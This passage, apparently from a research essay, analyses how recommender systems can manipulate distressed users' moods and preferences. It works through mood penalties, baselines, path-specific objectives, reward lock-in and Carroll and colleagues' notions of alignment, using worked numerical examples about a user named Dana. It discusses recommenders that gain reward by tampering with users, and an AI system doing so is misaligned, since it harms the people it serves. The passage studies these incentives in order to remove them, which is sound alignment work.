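The penalty on preferences would not protect Dana's mood, because it counts only changes in how much she values what she watches. If the feed made her miserable but left her as fond of cooking clips as before, the penalty would be zero. A penalty on mood itself would have the form

watch time − w × (mood drop beyond the baseline)

To use the penalty, a platform would need a measure of mood, a model of how feeds affect people in distress, a baseline and a value for the weight *w*. It would also need an experiment to check that the penalty works on real people.

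The measure of mood can't be based on engagement alone. In the simulation by Jain and colleagues, the software infers mood from engagement, so it could count Dana as happy while she watches grief videos for two hours. Their definition of a good mood includes high engagement, so their report that the system reduced engagement by only about 2% doesn't show that protecting mood has little effect on engagement.

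*MTRec* (2025) infers a hidden "mental reward", or satisfaction, from a user's behavior. It assumes that users act to maximize this satisfaction over time. That assumption fails for someone who keeps watching videos that make her feel worse, and the method could count her compulsion as satisfaction.

Asking people how they feel is more reliable. A platform could survey a random sample of users each day and train a model to predict everyone else's mood from their behavior. But the model may become inaccurate once a recommender is trained on its predictions. Suppose the model has learned that people who watch many sad videos tend to feel low. A recommender that shows fewer sad videos would then get credit for improving Dana's mood even if she felt no better. The platform would have to keep surveying people under the new policy and judge it by their answers.

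### A model that holds for people in distress

Most users are not in distress at any given moment, so a model trained on everyone's logs learns mainly from people who feel fine. If one user in twenty is in distress, the model could predict the other nineteen well and still be wrong about the one the penalty is supposed to protect. Engineers would need to check its errors separately for people who report a low mood.

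Distress may also change how people choose. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, users always pick something from the slate, though the researchers suggest adding an option to choose nothing. A model of mood needs this option, since a person may leave the app because she feels worse or because she feels better. The model also has to include recovery and outside events. Otherwise it will attribute the distress caused by a job loss to the feed. Platforms can reduce this error by randomizing some recommendations.

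For ethical reasons, a platform could randomly make distressed users' feeds less sad but not sadder. Its experiments would then provide little evidence about feeds that are sadder than usual, which are the most important ones to identify when applying the penalty.

Using simulated people might avoid the ethical problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), a language model played 50 users who were shown only action and horror films. They later tended to rate those genres higher, particularly after more than 20 pages of recommendations. This matches the mere exposure effect in people, but *SimUSER* says the result needs further validation. The language model may also be repeating what people have written about this effect, and film ratings are very different from mood.

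### Choosing a baseline

A penalty that uses a person's initial state as the baseline can keep her in a bad state. Suppose the record begins on the Friday when Dana already feels low. In that mood, a grief feed is worth 0.7 a day to her and a cooking feed 0.4. In her usual mood, the grief feed is worth 0.2 and the cooking feed 0.8. She would be low for all ten days with the grief feed, for three days with a random feed, and for only the first day with the cooking feed.

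| Ten-day value judged by | Grief feed | Cooking feed |
|---|---|---|
| Her mood on each day | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Her low mood on the first day | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Her mood with a random feed | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| Sum of all three | 17.5 | 18.4 |

A policy with no penalty and a ten-day horizon picks the cooking feed, because Dana enjoys it more once she has recovered. With only the initial-state term added, the grief feed scores 14.0 and the cooking feed 11.6, so the policy picks the grief feed. The penalty is meant to prevent manipulation, but here it would keep her sad because it counts her recovery as an unwanted shift.

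The random-feed term narrowly restores the better choice. If Dana's low mood would last four days with a random feed, the two sums are equal at 18.0, and if it would last any longer, the policy picks the grief feed. Its choice would depend on an estimate of how quickly she would have recovered with a random feed, which she never had.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot. A user, Charlie, at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought and trains the chatbot on his judgments at that time. The chatbot may then encourage those patterns, even if he would later have come to question them.

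The random-feed baseline also discourages a feed that helps people recover sooner. In the table, the cooking feed scores 7.6 when judged by Dana's actual mood but 6.8 when judged by her mood with a random feed, and the difference comes entirely from the two extra days on which she feels better. A penalty on mood could avoid this by counting only drops below the baseline.

The size of the induced shift also depends on whether the baseline is a random feed or no feed. Suppose Dana's mood after a week is 1 standard deviation below usual with the platform's feed, 0.8 below with a random feed and 0.5 below without the app. The induced shift is then 0.2 against the random feed and 0.5 against not using the app. The smaller figure measures only the effect of how the platform chooses videos, while the larger one also includes the other effects of using the app. A random feed still contains sad videos,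 in proportion to how many people post them. It might also bore Dana so much that she closes the app, which would bring the two baselines closer.

A random feed is not neutral either. In the 2022 simulation, random recommendations moved users toward one of the two attractors, while the engagement-trained policies moved them toward the other. The 2024 paper measures influence against a policy of doing nothing, which it acknowledges is hard to define in practice.

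Dana's usual mood over the previous months would be a more sensible starting point than her mood on Friday. But if someone has been depressed for a year, or her feed has been lowering her mood all along, her usual mood could already reflect the harm.

### Setting the weight

The weight *w* converts changes in mood into minutes of watch time. Suppose feed A gets 60 minutes of watching from Dana and lowers her mood by 0.05 standard deviations below the baseline, while feed B gets 57 minutes and has no effect on her mood. The penalized recommender picks B only if *w* is above 60 minutes per standard deviation. If feed A lowered her mood by 0.5 standard deviations, any weight above 6 minutes per standard deviation would be enough.

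A moderate weight could therefore protect very sensitive users with little loss of watch time, but only if the system can estimate the effect on each person. If feed A lowers mood by 0.5 standard deviations in one user out of 25 and not at all in the rest, the average effect is 0.02. A penalty based on that average would need a weight above 150 minutes to change anyone's feed.

A higher weight also amplifies errors in the mood estimates. If the estimates are typically off by 0.1 standard deviations, a weight of 60 turns this into an error of 6 minutes, twice the difference in watch time between the two feeds. The recommender would then often choose a feed because of noise in the estimates.

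### Testing the penalty on people

To test a mood penalty, a platform could randomly divide volunteers among its ordinary recommender, the same recommender with the penalty, and a version that limits how many sad videos appear close together. The third group matters because a simple limit, which needs no forecast of anyone's mood, might protect people just as well. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between any two groups would take about 6,300 people in each, or 19,000 in total.

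Before the trial starts, the platform should also record the mood difference that the model predicts between the groups. If the model predicts an improvement of 0.10 standard deviations and the surveys show 0.02, the model is wrong even though mood improved. As in any trial of sad feeds, the platform should compare the groups separately for people who felt low at the start, and regularly check everyone's symptoms.

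The trial should continue through several rounds of retraining. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* recommends judging interventions by their long-term effects on the whole system, because the recommender learns from the behavior they cause. If the penalty works, distressed users see fewer sad videos, so new logs contain fewer of their reactions to such videos. The model behind the penalty could then become less accurate about the content it is supposed to limit.

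No paper posted to the preprint server arXiv from 2024 to 2026 appears to test a penalty on induced shifts in real users or describe a platform that uses one. Platforms may have run such tests without publishing them.

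## Removing the incentive without a penalty, and whose judgment counts

A penalty on lowered mood needs a weight that converts mood into minutes of watch time. Designers can avoid choosing this weight if they train the recommender on an objective that excludes any gain from changing the user's mood. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed this approach in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). This approach removes the incentive behind user tampering, but the recommender can still lower people's moods without it.

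### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call part of the environment *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. Their main example is a person's political beliefs, which a designer may have no right to rank. Mood is a less obvious case, since nearly everyone would rather feel well. But a reward for good moods would also favor cheering up someone in mourning, and designers may not trust themselves to say when that is appropriate.

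A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of a recommendation that reach the reward without passing through the delicate state. To calculate it, designers choose a default action. They then work out the reward as if the system had taken the action under consideration, but the delicate state had developed as it would have after the default. The policy picks the action *a* with the largest value of

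E[U(a, Z_ā)]

where U is the total reward, ā is the default action and Z_ā is the path the delicate state would have followed after it.

In the earlier example, ordinary training without discounting favors video B (20 seconds, then 45 for the next video) over video A (30 seconds, then 30). Suppose B lengthens the second watch by lowering Dana's mood. If the default does not change her mood, the path-specific objective counts the next video as 30 seconds in both cases. A is then worth 60 seconds and B 50.

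Designers can estimate the default path by forecasting the user's state under a policy they trust, applying a rule for how it usually changes, or holding it at its present value. All three methods avoid ranking moods, but designers still need a model of mood, because they have to know how much of Dana's later watching comes from her mood to exclude that part. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't measure this, because they would have to show her a sad video and then observe her in the mood she would have had without it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest using simulations or further assumptions, and acknowledge that psychological states are hard to observe.

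### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

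An ordinary agent barges the person into the river, takes the short way and earns 10. If designers treat the person's position as delicate and hold it at "on the path" in the calculation, the short way is worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1. A penalty of 11 would also prevent barging in this simple case, but someone would have to know in advance that barging is wrong and how much to subtract.

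The agent still responds to changes it didn't aim for. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues say this flexibility is often what we want. In one version, the agent acts at random 10% of the time, so it occasionally barges by mistake and then collects the reward of 10, which raises its average reward to 1.43.

This is a serious weakness for Dana. Her job loss has already lowered her mood, so the policy takes the low mood as given and shows her the sad videos she now watches to the end. If they lower her mood further, the next decision takes that lower mood as given too. Like a profile loop, the mood loop doesn't need an incentive, so it continues even though the policy never uses her mood as a means to anything. The loop gain stays the same as long as the recommender reacts to her watch time as strongly as before.

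### Less drift in a simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, where people always become more interested in the topics they see. They treated interests, but not loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may fairly earn return visits through good service. They applied these objectives to the scores in population-based training.

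Over 100 runs, all three ways of estimating the default path reduced the change in users' interests. They caused no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Forecasting under a random policy worked slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as much as before, as intended. Context swapping slowed the change in interests at first but led to more change by the end.

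Interests still drifted under every method, and even random recommendations caused some drift. For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since many different things influence people.

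The small average effects in the feed experiments suggest that most people's moods are fairly stable in this sense too. But a mood loop matters most for unusually sensitive users, whose moods are not stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a user who is most interested in content that also radicalizes them. A recommender that shows that user what interests them will do harm even if it has no incentive to.

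The result also depends on what designers count as delicate. If they protect mood but not loyalty, a policy could still gain by making Dana's visits compulsive.

### Rewarding predicted engagement

Everitt and colleagues proposed a simpler version in 2021. Designers train a separate model of the user's preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, instead of the clicks it gets. The recommender then gets no extra reward for changing the user, because the model stays the same. In the terms of the path-specific approach, this method holds the delicate state at a fixed value. Farquhar and colleagues recommend doing so only if designers can record the initial state and expect it to change relatively little.

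Suppose the designers base their fixed model of Dana on the bad Sunday, when she watches grief videos for 90 seconds and cooking clips for 20. By Thursday she has recovered, and would watch a grief video for 5 seconds and a cooking clip for 30. An ordinary ranker would learn this from her swipes. The recommender with the fixed model keeps receiving a reward of 90 for each grief video, however quickly she swipes it away, so the change that was meant to prevent tampering also prevents the feed from correcting itself.

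An earlier paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), warns that an incentive to control one variable can lead to the same decisions as an incentive to control another. Dana's recommender is an example, since it gains nothing from her sadness but behaves much like one that does.

A model built before the bad week would protect her better because it would keep recommending cooking and football, but it would also keep recommending them if she lost interest for reasons of her own. Designers could update the model every month, but each update would also include any changes the feed had caused.

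*Discovering Agents* (2022) raises the further problem that the incentive may survive inside the model. Designers usually build such models by predicting clicks from past user data, so the predictions depend on how people reacted to what they saw. If the data show people watching for longer after a run of sad videos, the model may predict the same, and the recommender would again earn a reward for lowering people's moods. The model therefore has to describe what users want apart from the effects of earlier recommendations, and ordinary logs don't reveal this.

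### Eight answers to whose judgment counts

A fixed model scores the feed by the preferences Dana had when the designers built the model, while ordinary training on engagement scores it by her reactions at each moment. Every remedy has to rely on some version of the user's preferences, and these versions can conflict.

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight ways of choosing, which they call notions of alignment.

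| Notion | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards changing the person |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock the person in |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have been without the system | Gives up on improving on that path, and can still allow unwanted influence |
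| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The present person, for the present step only | Misses later harm, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers choose | Someone has to make that choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

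Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. It picks an acceptable policy where switching to any other acceptable one would either help no version or make at least one worse off.

The third row of the table leads to what Carroll and colleagues call *reward lock-in*. Suppose Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences. By his initial judgment, the best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he lost interest, the system would show him more until he believed again. Retraining on his new preferences may not help, because a believer who keeps seeing conspiracy theories is likely to ask for more.

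A system that follows a user's initial preferences can also move the user away from their initial state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that follows his initial preference encourages him to write and keeps him at it, although he is unhappy at every later step.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks causing unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. They assume that the system already knows all of the person's possible judgments and how those judgments change, so better data would not remove the problem. But their examples are small and constructed, so they show that a notion can fail but not how often it would. A notion that fails in the poet's case could still work well for most people who have had a bad week.

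### One bad week with three judges

In the ten-day example from the previous section, only the cooking feed lets Dana recover. In a low mood, she values the grief feed at 0.7 a day and the cooking feed at 0.4. In her usual mood, she values the grief feed at 0.2 and the cooking feed at 0.8. We also assume that a day without the app is worth 0.5 to her in either mood, and that she would recover within the ten days without the app.

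| Who judges all ten days | Grief feed | Cooking feed | No app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana in her low mood on the first day (initial) | 7.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Dana in her mood on the last day (final) | 7.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| Dana in her usual mood (privileged) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

As before, the grief feed scores higher under the initial judgment. The cooking feed scores higher under the final judgment, but only with these particular numbers. If the grief feed were worth 0.9 a day to her in a low mood, it would score 9.0, more than the cooking feed. The best policy would then keep her mood low until the last day, so that she would still approve of the grief feed when she judged it.

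ParetoUD rules out both feeds, because Dana prefers no app to the cooking feed when she is in a low mood, and no app to the grief feed when she is in her usual mood. If the values add up, a mixed feed with between a third and a half of its videos about grief would be acceptable in both moods. ParetoUD doesn't determine which mixture in that range to show, because adding grief videos always makes the feed better for one mood and worse for the other. If a day without the app were worth 0.65 to her in her usual mood, no mixture would pass, and the platform couldn't show her anything.

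Judging by what Dana wants in her usual mood seems the most sensible choice here. But if she had lost her father instead of her job, she might want ten days of videos about grief and still endorse them a year later. The numbers could be the same in both cases. Carroll and colleagues make this point with their example of Bob, in which the influence can look desirable if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. The designers therefore need information about Dana's situation that isn't in the model.

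### What users can do for themselves

Users can also protect themselves by changing what they watch. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh model a person with an initial opinion x₀ who sees recommendations with a stance of *u*. After a click, the new opinion is

αx₀ + βx + (1 − α − β)u

where x is the current opinion. Without a click, the last term disappears and the other two weights grow to fill the gap, so the person drifts back toward x₀.

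In their simulations, α is 0.25 and β is 0.2. Someone who starts at −1, completely against an issue, and clicks on every recommendation at +1 ends up at 0.375, mildly in favor. Someone who instead checks for drift every eight steps, and clicks less if it exceeds 0.1, ends each eight-step period close to their original opinion. In this example, that strategy also gives the best balance between enjoying the content and keeping the opinion.

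A later version, *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, adds friends and random clicks. After every step, the user checks whether their opinion has drifted too far and, if it has, divides their chance of clicking by a fixed number. The chance never goes back up. If clicking every time would push the opinion past the limit, the chance eventually falls to zero, so this self-protection ends with the user ignoring the recommender completely. Even then, friends who keep clicking can pass on some of its influence.

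Both versions assume a strong pull back to the starting point. With the values above, a person who stops clicking loses nine tenths of the drift in three steps. With the daily carry-over of 0.8 in the mood model, Dana would need about 11 days without sad videos to lose nine tenths of a low mood. She would also have to notice that her mood had fallen and judge how much of the fall came from the feed, which is harder than noticing a changed opinion, particularly after losing a job.

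*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) is about people who know what they want but don't always act on it. A deliberate part of the user decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive part determines how long they keep watching. For example, someone might want calm music for work but get drawn into songs by a favorite singer. To steer an algorithm that maximizes engagement, the user has to turn down the tempting content, giving up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later.

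When the other users' behavior strongly favors the tempting content, this pays only if the user looks far enough ahead. The number of recommendations the user has to take into account must exceed

r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the better item to the user and r(a) the value of the tempting one. If a cooking clip is worth 10 to Dana and a grief video 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead. If a low mood reduces the value of the cooking clip to 9, the number rises to 9. And if she comes to value the grief video more, she no longer has any reason to steer.

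A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, makes steering easier. Suppose Dana watches grief videos twice as long as cooking clips, and the click reduces her payoff by 1. With the original values of 10 and 8, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. She can also keep watching some of the grief videos, because the click already signals that she wants fewer. The result assumes that the platform responds to the signal and that users know how much each item is worth to them.

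These strategies are hardest for people in a low mood. They require attention, planning and a clear sense of one's usual self, and the symptoms of depression include trouble concentrating and loss of interest. A platform that relies on users to steer their own recommendations will therefore tend to give less protection to people in a low mood, who need it more.

### Asking users what they want

A platform can also ask people what they want and rank by the answers. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds. By a measure of rank agreement, these feeds were further from the engagement-maximizing feed than random feeds were. If people's own choices are the standard, a random feed like the one Carroll and colleagues used as a baseline in 2022 makes the engagement ranking look better than it is. The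 study concerns news, so the gap could be different for videos about grief.

How a platform asks people what they want also matters. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) compared feeds based on interviews about people's preferences with a baseline feed. Participants preferred the interview feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time, and had no preference in the rest. Feeds based on a structured form did about as well as the baseline. A settings page may capture much less of what people want than a conversation does.

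*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) re-ranks posts from a person's "For You" feed on Twitter according to a survey of their values. In one experiment, 141 participants saw this ranking next to Twitter's and had to say which followed a given value. The experiment tested whether people can recognize the difference, but it didn't measure whether they feel better after weeks with the new feed.

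Longer field results exist for other kinds of ranking. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* announced the results of a six-month trial by Stray and colleagues. A platform may therefore be able to change its ranking without losing engagement, but the trial found no improvement in well-being, and its rankings did not follow users' stated preferences.

Dana's answers would also depend on when the platform asked. On the bad Sunday she might request more videos about grief, and if the ranking followed that request for months, she would be stuck with them. The platform could instead ask on an ordinary day and let her decide in advance what should happen if she starts lingering on sad videos.

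She might then change her mind during the bad week. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a woman asks her AI assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later tells it to order fast food. Refusing the order would protect her health but override her present choice. A platform could hold Dana's new request until the next morning and then ask her to confirm it, which would delay her choice without overruling it.
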